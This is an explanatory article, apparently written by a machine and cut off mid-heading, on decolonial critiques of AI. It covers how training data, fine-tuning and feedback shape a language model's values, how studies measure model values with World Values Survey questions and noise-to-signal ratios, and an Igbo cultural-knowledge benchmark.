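# Decolonising AI: building local context, culture and community values into language models and software

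## What decolonising AI means and where a language model's values come from

Decolonising AI is a loose movement of scholars, activists and engineers who trace inequalities in artificial intelligence back to colonial rule and look for ways to undo them. Its ideas come from decolonial theory, a school of thought with roots in Latin America about why colonial hierarchies persisted after the empires ended. Computing researchers took up the theory in the 2010s. Much of their recent work concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models learn to predict text by training on very large collections of writing.

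The literature often treats a complaint about content and a complaint about power as one. The complaint about content is that models handle English far better than most languages of Africa and Asia, and lean towards the moral outlook of rich Western countries. The complaint about power is that a few companies, most of them American or Chinese, own the leading models, while the people whose writing and labour went into them have almost no say in what happens to the models.

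### Colonialism, coloniality and decolonial computing

Varshney (2024), in *Decolonial AI Alignment*, defines colonialism as one country controlling another and exploiting it, economically and in other ways. Spain, for example, conquered the Aztec and Inca lands, governed them and worked huge numbers of their people to death. Ali (2016), in *A Brief Introduction to Decolonial Computing*, quotes an estimate that by the 1930s Europe's colonies and former colonies covered 84.6 per cent of the world's land. Most of the remaining colonies won independence in the decades after the Second World War.

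Coloniality is what remained of colonialism after colonial rule ended. In *Coloniality and Modernity/Rationality*, the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano (2007) describes how it took hold. Colonisers first suppressed the ways conquered peoples produced and recorded knowledge, while taking whatever was useful to them, especially in mining and agriculture. They imposed their own beliefs and forms of expression. Later they taught part of European learning to a select few, whom they drew into their institutions. Eventually they hardly needed force, because European culture had become attractive for the access to power it gave. The ranking of cultures could therefore survive without a colonial governor to enforce it. Quijano gives the example of African sculpture, which Western artists used as exotic inspiration while the European art world refused to treat it as equal to European art.

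In Quijano's account, European thought treated Europeans as the people who know things and everyone else as objects to know about. *Insidious by Design* (2026), a study of bias in language models written with South African universities in mind, takes a modern version of this claim from Ndlovu-Gatsheni, that African researchers supply raw experience while the concepts come from abroad. The models in that study produced fluent, plausible text with no obvious slurs, which makes the slant harder to resist. *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (2026) similarly argues that colonial administrations governed through language, and that software that understands colonial languages well and Indigenous ones badly continues that arrangement in digital infrastructure.

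Quijano's theory interprets five centuries of history, and a single finding probably could not refute it. He concedes that coloniality does not explain every form of domination. The theory seems most useful for suggesting where to look, and each claim about a model still needs its own evidence.

Decolonial computing applies this perspective to machines. Ali, a lecturer at the Open University in Britain, describes it as asking who does the computing, from where, and what computing means as a result. At a minimum, he wants practitioners to consider their own racial and geographical position when they design or study a system, and to try to build with and for people at the margins of the world economy, using those people's own knowledge and aiming to reduce the imbalance of power. His example is ubiquitous computing, the branch of the field concerned with wearable devices, gestures and sensors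 in everyday surroundings. Its theorists write about "the body" in general. Ali argues that these mostly white, male, Western researchers describe a body without race, and so treat a particular kind of body as universal.

Ali argues more broadly that modernity rests on colonialism and computing is modern, so computing is colonial. As stated, this argument is too broad, because the same reasoning would make vaccination and the postal service colonial, and it gives no way to tell a more colonial program from a less colonial one. Ali seems aware of this problem. In the talk *Decolonising Computing?*, Ali was close to agnostic about whether anyone can decolonise computing, and said that advocates must make the case for each phenomenon separately. Ali (2021), in *Decolonising computing?*, also questions whether computing deserves such a central place.

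### Decolonial theory applied to AI

Most later work on decolonial AI starts from *Decolonial AI*, which Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020) wrote to help AI researchers foresee harm by looking at history. Two of the three worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. The paper uses two terms from the study of empires. The metropole is the centre of power, originally the colonising country. The periphery holds less power and contests the metropole's authority over its daily life. *Decolonial AI* suggests that today's technology corporations could count as metropoles, with consumers and civil society at the periphery.

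Mohamed and colleagues illustrate these terms with examples. "Ghost workers", often in former colonies, label the data that AI systems depend on, for very low pay and with few protections. At the 2019 G20 summit, South Africa, India and Indonesia did not sign the Osaka Track, a declaration on how data should move between countries, because they did not think it represented their interests. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica tested its tools on Nigeria's 2015 election and Kenya's 2017 election, partly because data protection law was weaker there than in Britain. Mohamed and colleagues say the firm meant to use the tools later in American and British elections. That order fits Nigeria better than Kenya, which voted after both the Brexit referendum and the 2016 American presidential election.

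A sceptic can accept all of this and still ask what colonial history adds, since weak law and low wages already explain why a company would go to Nairobi. Mohamed and colleagues would answer that the weak law and low wages have a history too, and they cite economic research that ties present inequality to past colonial activity. Another of their cases fits both views. The data firm Palantir tested predictive policing in New Orleans without public approval, and the burden fell disproportionately on African Americans. One can read this as a periphery inside a rich country, with its own history of slavery and medical experimentation, or as a sign that companies test on whoever is least able to object, whether or not they live in a former colony.

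The paper distinguishes three views of what decolonising knowledge would involve. On the decentring view, people should stop imitating the West and rebuild knowledge around local histories and problems. An example is the Kenyan novelist Ngũgĩ wa Thiong'o's call to replace English as the unquestioned language of teaching. On the additive-inclusive view, existing knowledge stays, and other ways of producing knowledge are recognised and given room to grow. On the engagement view, people should examine science itself critically, including who takes part, whose interests it serves and which assumptions have gone unexamined. These views lead to quite different language model projects. Someone who holds the decentring view would build a new model around a language such as Swahili. Someone who holds the additive-inclusive view would add Swahili to an existing model, and someone who holds the engagement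 view would ask who requested the model and what it is for.

Mohamed and colleagues propose three tactics. The first is a "critical technical practice", a phrase they take from the computer scientist Philip Agre, in which engineers question the assumptions of their work as they do it instead of leaving ethics to a review at the end. The second is reverse tutelage, in which the centre learns from the periphery through dialogue, documentation and shared design. They give the modest example of a system for scoring how toxic a comment is. Affected users exposed its faults, and its developers documented improvements in later releases. The third is to renew political community by replacing benevolence towards poorer countries with solidarity, and by supporting grassroots groups such as Black in AI and the Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine-learning organisation.

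They acknowledge the theory's limits. The contrast between metropole and periphery can become a crude split between "the West and the rest", which hides differences within each. Grand narratives of injustice can also lead scholars to speak for the oppressed. To address these problems, they propose drawing on other disciplines, including economics and literary history. They also say that their tactics are not a conclusive method, so a laboratory that adopts all three has no obvious way to tell whether it has succeeded.

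Tacheva and Ramasubramanian (2023), in *AI Empire*, try to get round the crude split by describing a network with several centres, in which the Chinese firms Alibaba and ByteDance sit alongside those of Silicon Valley. They name five mechanisms through which the network keeps its hold:

- Extractivism is the logic of taking labour, minerals and data from people and places for the profit of others.
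- Automation hands decisions about such things as housing or welfare to machines that look objective, while poorly paid people do much of the work behind the scenes.
- Essentialism reduces varied groups of people to a few fixed, measurable traits.
- Surveillance watches whole populations, and marginalised ones most closely, as with the mass collection of face scans and DNA from Uyghurs in China.
- Containment uses technology to police where people belong and what they can reach, for instance by restricting internet access during protests.

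Varshney adds a sixth, moral absolutism, for the case where a company treats its own ethics as universally correct.

Mohamed and colleagues hope to change how AI researchers work, but Tacheva and Ramasubramanian hold that nobody can reform AI from within the system that produced it, and that trying may make the harm worse. Their own best example is hard to reconcile with this claim. In May 2023, African content moderators for Facebook and TikTok voted in Nairobi to form a union. A union bargains over the terms of work within an existing industry, and most people would call better pay for moderators a reform. The disagreement still matters for all technical work in this field, because on Tacheva and Ramasubramanian's view, improving a model's Swahili is at most a cosmetic repair.

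### Whose choices enter a language model

These accounts are about AI as a whole. To find out how values get into a particular model, it helps to trace how it was built and ask who made which decisions at each stage.

Asking where a model's values come from is different from the more familiar question of whether it is biased. Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Bias to Positionality*, point out that bias means deviation from a standard. The law sets a standard for a hiring program, but nothing comparable exists for an essay on marriage or a summary of a war. They cite a review of 189 papers on AI bias, which found that 82 per cent gave no working definition of the word. They propose instead to treat every model as reflecting a particular position, which builds up in layers as successive groups of people work on the model.

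**Data selection.** The first choices about training data are made by millions of writers who did not know their text would be used to train a model, and the next by the people who run web crawlers. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) puts Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use, at roughly 300 billion web pages, but its size does not make it balanced. Javanese has more than 69 million speakers but little presence on the platforms that matter for training, while Icelandic, with about 320,000, has a disproportionately large one. Iceland was itself long under Danish rule, so the contrast probably owes as much to present wealth as to past foreign rule. Developers then filter the crawled text. The makers of C4, a widely used training corpus, meant to remove harmful content, but according to Murray-Rust and colleagues, their filter also removed African-American English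 and text about LGBTQ people. A community can make these choices itself, as the broadcaster Te Hiku Media does for Māori under its own licence, but this is rare.

Before training, a tokeniser cuts the text into the units that a model reads and writes. Engineers usually build one by counting which strings of characters occur most often in a sample and giving those strings their own entries in a vocabulary of fixed size. A common English word gets a single entry. A word from a language that barely appears in the sample is split into fragments, so the same sentence in that language takes more units and costs more to process. The engineers choose the sample and the vocabulary size, mostly with efficiency in mind.

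**Pre-training.** Here the model guesses the next unit of text over and over, and an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so as to reduce the average error. Some simple arithmetic governs which languages count. Suppose language 1 supplies a share w₁ of the training text and the model's average error on it is L₁, and likewise for the others. Training then reduces the total

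L = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + w₃L₃ + …

A language with a share of one in ten thousand has almost no effect on L, however many people speak it. Engineers can raise its share by repeating its texts or collecting more, so the weights w depend on their decisions as well as on what is on the internet. Only the very rich can afford to make these decisions, since Varshney notes that pre-training may take months on thousands of high-end processors.

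**Fine-tuning.** A freshly pre-trained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore train it further on a smaller set of example requests and good replies, and whoever writes the replies decides what good looks like. Outsiders can join in at this point if the company lets them download the weights. Jacaranda Health, an organisation working in East Africa, took Meta's Llama 2, continued its training on 322 million tokens of Swahili, and then fine-tuned it to answer questions about health and farming. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, makes such work cheaper. It leaves the original table of weights W alone and adds a correction, the product of two thin tables B and A:

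W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With B eight columns wide and A eight rows deep, the correction needs only 65,536. A community cannot use this method on the model that works best in its language if the owner keeps that model closed.

**Human or AI feedback.** Next, people compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, and the developer trains the model towards the preferred kind. The raters use their own judgement, but within the company's instructions, so hiring Kenyans for this work does not make a model's values Kenyan. Tacheva and Ramasubramanian report that workers for subcontractors in Kenya did most of it for ChatGPT, for less than two dollars an hour. With AI feedback, another model judges the answers against written principles, which Anthropic, the maker of Claude, calls a constitution. In principle, this gives company staff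 more direct influence over the result, but Murray-Rust and colleagues cite evidence that models commonly fail to follow their constitutions.

The **system prompt** is a block of instructions on the model's identity, style and limits, which the model receives before the conversation starts. The instructions come from product teams or from a business that has built a service on top of the model. This is the layer where a company comes closest to stating its values, but it is also the one users are least likely to read, because most platforms keep the instructions secret and tell the model to do the same.

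Last, an **output filter**, either a small classifier or a second model, may check each answer and block those that break a rule. The people who define the rules and those who labelled the classifier's training examples determine which answers are blocked. They can repeat the mistake that C4's makers made at the beginning. Mohamed and colleagues cite research on hate-speech detectors that marked Black and queer vernacular as toxic.

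The upper layers do not fully override the lower ones. Varshney judges that a model's behaviour now depends as much on the later stages as on the training data, which would make adapting a model cheaper. But Murray-Rust and colleagues collect cases in which the lower layers still affect the output, such as a model whose own stance persists under a persona the user has requested. *Generative artificial intelligence and the marginalization of minoritized knowledges in higher education* (2026) also warns of a feedback loop, in which model output goes onto the web and then into the next training corpus, reinforcing the slant of the last generation. It supports this warning with an experiment on the image generator DALL-E 3, which left out or sidelined non-Western traditions when asked for pictures of anthropological concepts. Applying that result to text is an inference, and the strength of the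 loop depends on how much machine-written text developers keep and how much new human writing they add.

### Representation and control

At almost every stage, the company that builds the model either makes the choice or sets the terms on which others make it. Representation and control therefore need to be treated as separate aims. Representation concerns what a model has learned and outputs about a people, their language and their values, while control concerns who owns, governs and profits from the data, the model and the software.

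In 2023 Google executives said on American television that the company's chatbot, Bard, had picked up Bengali without explicit instruction. Tacheva and Ramasubramanian object that nobody had set out to serve Bengali speakers and that any linguistic diversity was a lucky side effect. That seems too dismissive of representation. A Bengali speaker with a question about a sick child is better off with a model that understands the question, whatever its makers intended.

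They have a stronger case about control. A model cannot learn a language that is absent from its data, so Google's model must have learned Bengali from text that Bengali writers produced. Those writers got no share in the product and no vote on its rules. Google alone decided to replace Bard with Gemini in February 2024.

The remedies divide in the same way. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* calls for new evaluation metrics that give weight to the features of minority languages, datasets that communities govern, and ways to return some of AI's economic value to the people whose language trained it. Google could have adopted the metrics and improved Bard's Bengali without giving anything up, but the other two proposals would have required it to hand over authority or money.

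## Measuring a model's values with survey questions

To show that a language model favours one people's values over another's, researchers need to measure the model's values and people's values on the same scale. Most studies measure people's values with the World Values Survey, whose interviewers have questioned national samples about religion, family, politics and trust since 1981. According to *Aligned but Flattened* (2026), its seventh wave ran from 2017 to 2021 and had 259 questions, with versions in each region's main languages. Researchers give the model the same questions and treat its replies as if they came from a survey respondent. This costs very little, which probably helps explain why so many papers do it. It is much less clear whether an answer from a model means the same thing as one from a person.

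### From ten answers to a point on a map

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel condensed the survey into a cultural map that shows each country as a point. The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which stress tolerance, gender equality, political participation and quality of life. The vertical axis runs from traditional values, such as religious faith and obedience to authority, up to secular-rational values.

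The coordinates come from the answers to ten questions. Respondents say how happy they are, whether they trust most people, whether more respect for authority would be good, and whether they have signed a petition. They also say how important God is in their lives, how justifiable they find homosexuality and abortion, and how proud they are of their nationality. Finally, they pick two national goals from a list of four (order, a greater say in government, lower inflation and free speech) and up to five qualities that children should learn at home.

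Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) placed models on this map in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, and later studies have borrowed much of their method. The final version, from 2024, covers five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, and 107 countries and territories. In each prompt, the researchers told the model that it was "an average human being" answering a survey, gave the question and asked for only a number or option in reply. They set the temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is, to zero. They also tried nine small variations on the opening line, such as "a typical person" and "a world citizen", with every model except GPT-3, which OpenAI had withdrawn by then.

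The questions use different scales, so the next step turns each answer into a distance from the human average:

z = (answer − human mean) / human standard deviation

*Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) uses survey data in which people rate homosexuality on a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). The average rating is 3.58, with a standard deviation of 3.21. A model that answers 10 is therefore two standard deviations above the average person (z = (10 − 3.58) / 3.21 = 2).

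Principal component analysis then reduces the ten z-scores to two numbers. It finds the weighted sum of answers on which people differ most, and then another, uncorrelated with it, that captures as much as possible of the remaining differences:

PC1 = a₁z₁ + a₂z₂ + … + a₁₀z₁₀

PC2 = b₁z₁ + b₂z₂ + … + b₁₀z₁₀

The weights a and b come entirely from the human data, after a rotation that makes the two axes easier to interpret. Tao and colleagues apply the same weights to the model's answers, then stretch and shift the results to fit the published map:

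x = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38

y = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01

They average these coordinates over a country's respondents to get one point for the country, and over the different wordings to get one point for a model. They measure cultural alignment as the straight-line distance between the two points, so a shorter distance means a closer match.

The map's two axes capture only 39 per cent of the variation among individual respondents in Tao and colleagues' data, whereas Inglehart and Welzel report that they capture more than 70 per cent of the variation between countries. The map therefore summarises countries better than individuals, and it is not obvious whether a model is more like a country or an individual.

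On this map, GPT-4o was closest to Finland (a distance of 0.20) and Andorra (0.21), and furthest from Jordan (4.10), Libya (4.00) and Ghana (3.95). All five models leaned towards self-expression, and as a group they were nearest to the English-speaking countries and Protestant Europe. They varied much more on the vertical axis. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o gave more secular answers, GPT-4-turbo gave more traditional ones, and GPT-3 and GPT-4 stayed near the world average. There was no trend over time.

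Tao and colleagues suggest that the lean may come from the English prompts, the training text or the values of an American development team, among other possible causes, but their experiment cannot separate these. They also warn that a model's survey answers may not predict what it does in ordinary conversation. Most of the later dispute is about whether the survey answers are consistent with one another.

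### Stability, extrapolability and steerability

All ten of Tao and colleagues' opening lines are close paraphrases, so averaging over them offers limited protection. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) made larger changes to the procedure in *Randomness, Not Representation*. They tested three assumptions behind most surveys of models, using five leading models of 2024 or early 2025: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large.

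**Stability** is the assumption that a measured leaning comes from the model, not the design of the test. Khan and colleagues took 180 opinion questions with human answers from 15 countries. They reversed the order of the options, or asked models to answer with an option's text instead of its number, without changing the meaning. With answers rescaled from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between countries was 0.114. Changing only the format often shifted the models' answers by more than that.

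Khan and colleagues also had models judge pairs of cover letters that GPT-4o had rewritten in contrasting cultural tones, such as individualist and collectivist. Asking the models for reasons before the rating had a large effect on their preference between long-term and short-term orientation (0.770) but almost none on their attitudes to hierarchy (0.015), so some measurements were stable.

**Extrapolability** is the assumption that a model which matches a culture on a few issues will match it on others. Khan and colleagues tested this by having the models answer a 24-question survey by the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede on behalf of 65 countries. The survey scores cultures on six dimensions, including individualism and acceptance of hierarchy. The researchers sorted the countries into clusters using all six dimensions, then again using fewer. With only one or two, the clusters matched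 the full version little better than chance. The human data showed much the same pattern, so the result is evidence against short questionnaires in general, and also against relying on a map with only two axes.

**Steerability** is the assumption that a prompt can make a model answer as people of a given country do. Even with prompts that an optimiser had tuned on sample answers, the models' answers were on average 1.94 times as far from the human answers as the countries' answers were from each other. With a hand-written prompt, they were 6.14 times as far. Part of that gap probably comes from the comparison itself, because a country's answer is an average over many people, which pulls it towards the middle of the scale, while a model picks one option per question. A real Nigerian's answers might also be further from the Nigerian average than that average is from the Brazilian one.

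Mazeika and others reported in an earlier study that GPT-4o, when forced to choose between two outcomes, valued lives in some countries above lives in others. Khan and colleagues also found unequal values when they offered a four-point scale without a middle, but when they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. The headline result therefore depended on a design decision that few readers would have noticed. The neutral answers do not prove that GPT-4o has no such preference, because forced choices can reveal preferences that a respondent would rather hide. Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers register their methods before they see the results, and do not conclude that measuring cultural alignment is hopeless.

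### The noise-to-signal ratio

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, return to the cultural map and compare the noise in a model's answers with the differences researchers want to measure with them. They queried twelve models in May and July 2026 and used 88 countries with complete data on the ten questions.

Most of the models were small and far from new. Nine have between 1.5 and 8 billion weights, few enough to run on a good personal computer. The others are GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both from 2024, and the more recent Claude Sonnet 4.6. Nguyen and Ahmad used thirty prompts, made up of ten opening lines in each of three tones. The standard tone copied Tao and colleagues, the friendly one invited the model to share its honest thoughts, and the combative one demanded a direct and decisive answer. For each model and question they then calculated a noise-to-signal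 ratio:

NSR = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_models

Here σ_seed is the standard deviation of the model's answers across ten runs of the same prompt with different random seeds, σ_prompt is the standard deviation across the thirty prompts, and σ_models is the standard deviation of the models' average answers. When the ratio is above 1, the noise in one model's answers exceeds the typical difference between models.

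This example uses invented numbers, and three answers instead of ten or thirty. Suppose a model rates the importance of God at 5, 6 and 7 when it gets the same prompt three times, so the seed noise is 1. With three different wordings it answers 4, 6 and 8, so the prompt noise is 2. The three models in the study average 4, 6 and 8, so the spread between models is also 2. The ratio is (1 + 2) / 2 = 1.5, and the model fails. If the other two models had averaged 2 and 10, the spread would be 4 and the ratio 0.75, and the same model would pass with the same answers.

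In the real data, three of the 120 pairs of model and question dropped out because the model refused to answer. The ratio exceeded 1 for 49 of the remaining 117, or 42 per cent, and the median ratio was 0.87. Abortion was the least reliable question. The table shows each model's failures and its average position under the standard tone.

| Model | Weights (billions) | x (self-expression) | y (secular) | Questions with NSR above 1 |
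|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 | 1.81 | 3.96 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | undisclosed | 1.28 | 0.39 | 1 of 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | undisclosed | 6.05 | −1.72 | 2 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 | 3.38 | −0.60 | 2 of 10 |
| Mistral-7B | 7 | 3.66 | −1.51 | 4 of 10 |
| AceGPT-7B | 7 | none | none | 4 of 9 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 8 | none | none | 4 of 8 |
| Gemma2-2B | 2 | 0.88 | 2.11 | 5 of 10 |
| Phi3-Mini | 3.8 | 3.00 | −1.16 | 5 of 10 |
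| GPT-4o | undisclosed | 3.66 | 0.18 | 6 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 | 2.72 | 3.77 | 7 of 10 |
| Yi-6B | 6 | 3.28 | 0.53 | 9 of 10 |

These counts depend partly on how the two kinds of noise are combined, and adding them is the strictest way. On national pride, GPT-4o-mini has a seed noise of 0.32, a prompt noise of 0.51 and a spread between models of 0.70, which gives a ratio of 1.18. The usual formula for independent errors, the square root of the summed squares, would give 0.86, and the model would pass. Claude's seed noise is zero only because Nguyen and Ahmad could not vary its seed, so its true ratios may be higher. The highest ratio, 5.56 for AceGPT-7B on abortion, is based on five usable answers from the ten repeated runs and nine from the thirty prompts.

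Changing the tone moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.41 units on the map, while Qwen2.5-3B never moved more than 0.11. For comparison, Tao and colleagues measured 4.10 units between GPT-4o and Jordan, although the units are not strictly the same because Nguyen and Ahmad built their map from country averages instead of individual answers. Much of Mistral's movement may come from a single question, which asks how important God is. The model's ratings had a standard deviation of 3.74 across the prompts, on a ten-point scale, and only 18 of the 30 prompts produced a usable answer.

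Two models could not be placed on the map because they left some questions unanswered. Llama3.1-8B refused to rate homosexuality or abortion under any of the thirty prompts, and AceGPT-7B, a model adapted for Arabic, gave no usable answer on national pride under any of them. Developers' safety training tends to discourage opinions on the subjects that most separate countries on the map. Rewording a question to avoid refusals can make the answers noisier. When Nguyen and Ahmad asked about "the role of God" to get around AceGPT's refusals, that question became the noisiest of the ten, whereas it ranked sixth with the survey's own wording.

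A model with a low ratio can still land in an implausible position. Qwen2.5-3B passed on every question, yet it lies above the top edge of Nguyen and Ahmad's chart of countries. GPT-4o-mini, also among the steadiest models, sits furthest towards self-expression. One reason is that a model can give the same extreme answer every time. Both GPT-4o models rated homosexuality 10 out of 10 under every prompt, far above the human average of 3.58. Nguyen and Ahmad say that their ratio checks whether repeated measurements agree (reliability), not whether the questions measure culture in a model at all (validity).

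### Why the general lean survives

Nguyen and Ahmad confirm the Western lean that Tao and colleagues found, although they reject the map positions as precise measurements. All ten models with a position fall on the self-expression side, including those from China and France. The formula for x places the average country at 0.38, and the lowest model, Gemma2-2B, is at 0.88. Mistral would have moved from 3.66 to 1.25, still on the self-expression side, even if its whole 2.41-unit shift had been towards survival values. But the friendly and combative tones pushed the models, on average, further towards self-expression.

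The noise-to-signal ratio measures whether models can be told apart, so it cannot settle whether they lean towards Western values. In another invented example, three models rate homosexuality at 8.5, 9 and 9.5 on average, a spread of 0.5. If one has a seed noise of 0.3 and a prompt noise of 0.3, its ratio is 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2 and it fails. But even the lowest of the three averages is 4.92 points above the human average of 3.58, a gap about eight times the noise. Models that share a lean more closely are harder to tell apart, so they score worse. A test of the lean would compare the noise with the distance between the model and a human population.

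Random errors tend to cancel out when researchers average over many questions, prompts and models, but a lean that the models share remains. Finding the same lean in ten models out of ten is still weaker evidence than it sounds, because their makers train them on much of the same internet text and sometimes on the output of other companies' models.

"Western" describes what the models share only loosely, because the self-expression side of the map also includes Latin American countries such as Uruguay. On the vertical axis, the ten models range from −1.72 to 3.96, with no common direction. The evidence supports the claim that these models, when asked in English, give answers typical of more tolerant and individualist societies, but not the claim that GPT-4o has the values of one particular country, such as Finland.

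Nguyen and Ahmad also question the usual explanation that models lean as they do because of the mix of languages in their training data. They point out that the Chinese Qwen models are not positioned near China and that Arabic training did not give AceGPT an Arab position. This seems a weak test, because the models were small, every prompt was in English, and a refusal reveals little about a model's values.

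### Newer models and other yardsticks

By late 2026, researchers had measured more capable models, though mostly with different questions. Daryani and colleagues tested four of them on 40 countries: OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and the Chinese model Qwen3.6-Plus. They asked each model what share of a country's adults would choose each option, rather than asking for its own answer. This removes the mismatch between a single reply and a national average. Their map has a smaller scale, on which a typical country lies 0.40 units from the centre. With the country named, the models' average error was between 0.15 and 0.24.

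Three of the four models still placed countries too far towards self-expression, Qwen by 0.118 units, GPT by 0.085 and Claude by 0.043. Gemini showed no such error. On the vertical axis, Qwen placed countries slightly too far towards secular values, and the three American models placed them slightly too far towards traditional ones. Some of the largest errors were for Thailand, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. Most of these have plenty of text online, so a shortage of data probably doesn't fully explain the errors. The models' picture of a country was also four and a half to seven years behind its latest survey on average.

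These results are compatible with Tao and colleagues', because a model can roughly reproduce Jordanians' views when asked about them and still answer more like a Finn when the prompt doesn't mention Jordan. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) found a similar lean in advice, which is closer to how people use these systems. It scored 840 replies by GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini to personal dilemmas from ten countries against the World Values Survey. The advice was more individualist than the surveyed populations, most of all for Nigeria. Japan was the only country for which the advice was less individualist. The gap was wider for dilemmas about marriage and gender roles, and it reversed for dilemmas about authority at work.

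A model can also match a country's average answers fairly well but misrepresent how groups within it differ, such as young and old Mexicans. In *Population Fidelity*, da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026) compared models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, with up to 687 groups defined by characteristics such as country, age, sex and education. The median score for matching each group's answers was about 0.83 out of 1, but the score for reproducing the similarities and differences between groups was about 0.06.

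Most of the work on the map uses English prompts, but translating them would not simply reveal each language's culture. In *Clash of Languages* (2026), the prompt language changed models' answers on political topics, but the gap between two languages could shrink or reverse from one topic to the next. Language groups based on the models' answers barely matched a standard list of world civilisations, with a median agreement of 0.03, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

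Using a different theory of values can also change the result. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's scheme, which scores people on motives such as power, security and self-direction. It sorted survey respondents into five types and found that the models most resembled the smallest, which made up 10.5 per cent of people and had extreme scores for power and high scores for self-direction. People of this type are concentrated in South America and Eastern Europe, which are not the regions the cultural map would lead one to expect.

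A decolonial critic has reason to question the survey itself. The World Values Survey association describes the movement of countries towards the secular, self-expressive corner of the map as "an emancipatory moral progression". Protestant Europe is already in that corner, so on this reading the map ranks cultures as well as describing them, much as Quijano says European thought did. Researchers can use the survey data and reject the ranking, but the choice of questions still limits what they can find. None of the ten questions covers what a person owes to relatives or neighbours, a central concern of Ubuntu, the family of southern African ideas in which a person is a person through other people. A model could therefore match South Africa's position on the map exactly and still fail to give a sensible answer about these obligations.

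## Testing cultural knowledge with the people who hold it

Value surveys record what people approve of, but not what a proverb means or how a family mourns. Testing that kind of knowledge requires questions from within the culture and someone who can recognise a wrong answer.

Many benchmarks have neither. A common shortcut is to translate an English test, which mostly shows whether a model can follow Western content in another language. Questions about local life can also be flawed. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) points out that BLEnD, a well-known benchmark of everyday life, asks for the main Thanksgiving dish in Northern Nigeria, where people do not celebrate Thanksgiving.

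A model's fluency in a language can hide gaps in its knowledge of the culture. The model can learn grammar from almost any text, including translated news, but it can learn what a ritual means only if someone has written that down. The Igbo, a people of about 30 million in southern Nigeria, pass on much of their knowledge by word of mouth.

### The Igbo benchmark

Uzor and colleagues built their benchmark, CAB-Igbo, from community sources instead of web pages. Its 296 questions cover food, festivals, family, proverbs, etiquette and funerals. A native speaker and an Igbo linguist designed and reviewed the questions. Other native speakers then checked every question, and the team rewrote or dropped any they could not agree on.

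Each question exists in English and Igbo, and in two formats. The multiple-choice version has three wrong options, each based on a particular misunderstanding: a Western assumption, a shallow description, a Yoruba or Hausa custom in place of the Igbo one, or a pan-African stereotype. The open-ended version asks for an explanation in two to four sentences.

One item concerns the proverb "E kechaa n'obi eke na mkpuke". A good answer is that people share resources first across the extended family and then within the nuclear family. A model that picks the Western option, that people should divide everything into equal individual portions and ignore family hierarchy, misreads a proverb about kinship as one about individualism.

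The eight models were small or well behind the frontier by October 2026. One of them, AfriqueQwen 14B, had extra training on African languages. Uzor and colleagues tested each model entirely in English, entirely in Igbo, and with English instructions but an Igbo question. In the multiple-choice test, models answered either without a persona or as one of ten personas. Each persona combined one of five roles, such as a widow or a professor, with one of two states: Imo, the reference point for standard Igbo, or Ebonyi, which has a less documented dialect.

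An Igbo linguist scored 1,415 open answers to 59 of the questions without knowing which model had written each one. Four scales, running from 0 to 2, measured epistemic fidelity (whether the content is true to Igbo culture), representational richness (its depth), linguistic quality (grammar and fluency) and pragmatic proficiency (whether the answer suits the situation).

| Model | Multiple choice, all English (%) | Multiple choice, all Igbo (%) | Epistemic fidelity (0–2) | Linguistic quality (0–2) |
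|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 99.2 | 98.1 | 0.53 | 1.99 |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.2 | 91.1 | 0.06 | 2.00 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 96.4 | 86.6 | 0.07 | 1.94 |
| AfriqueQwen 14B | 99.5 | 74.4 | 0.10 | 1.74 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.0 | 46.1 | 0.06 | 1.93 |
| Llama 3 8B Lite | 96.8 | 64.8 | 0.01 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.3 | 51.5 | 0.03 | 0.80 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 73.0 | 28.7 | 0.04 | 1.35 |

GPT-OSS 20B's multiple-choice scores are low mainly because it often used up its output limit on reasoning and returned nothing. The other seven models chose the right option at least 96 per cent of the time in English but could rarely explain it. On the 59 questions the linguist scored, GPT-4o mini picked the right option 87.0 per cent of the time and gave a fully accurate explanation 2.3 per cent of the time, although its language was faultless. Gemini's figures were 97.2 and 26.0 per cent. No other model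 explained more than 4.5 per cent of the items correctly.

Asking the question in Igbo instead of English made no significant difference to fidelity for six of the eight models, so translation does not explain the gap. Gemini's fidelity rose from 0.24 entirely in English to 0.78 entirely in Igbo.

Personas raised multiple-choice accuracy for some models and lowered it for others. Switching the persona's state from Imo to Ebonyi never changed accuracy by more than 0.6 points, but this is weak evidence about regional knowledge because the correct option was the same for both states.

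### Recognising, knowing and explaining

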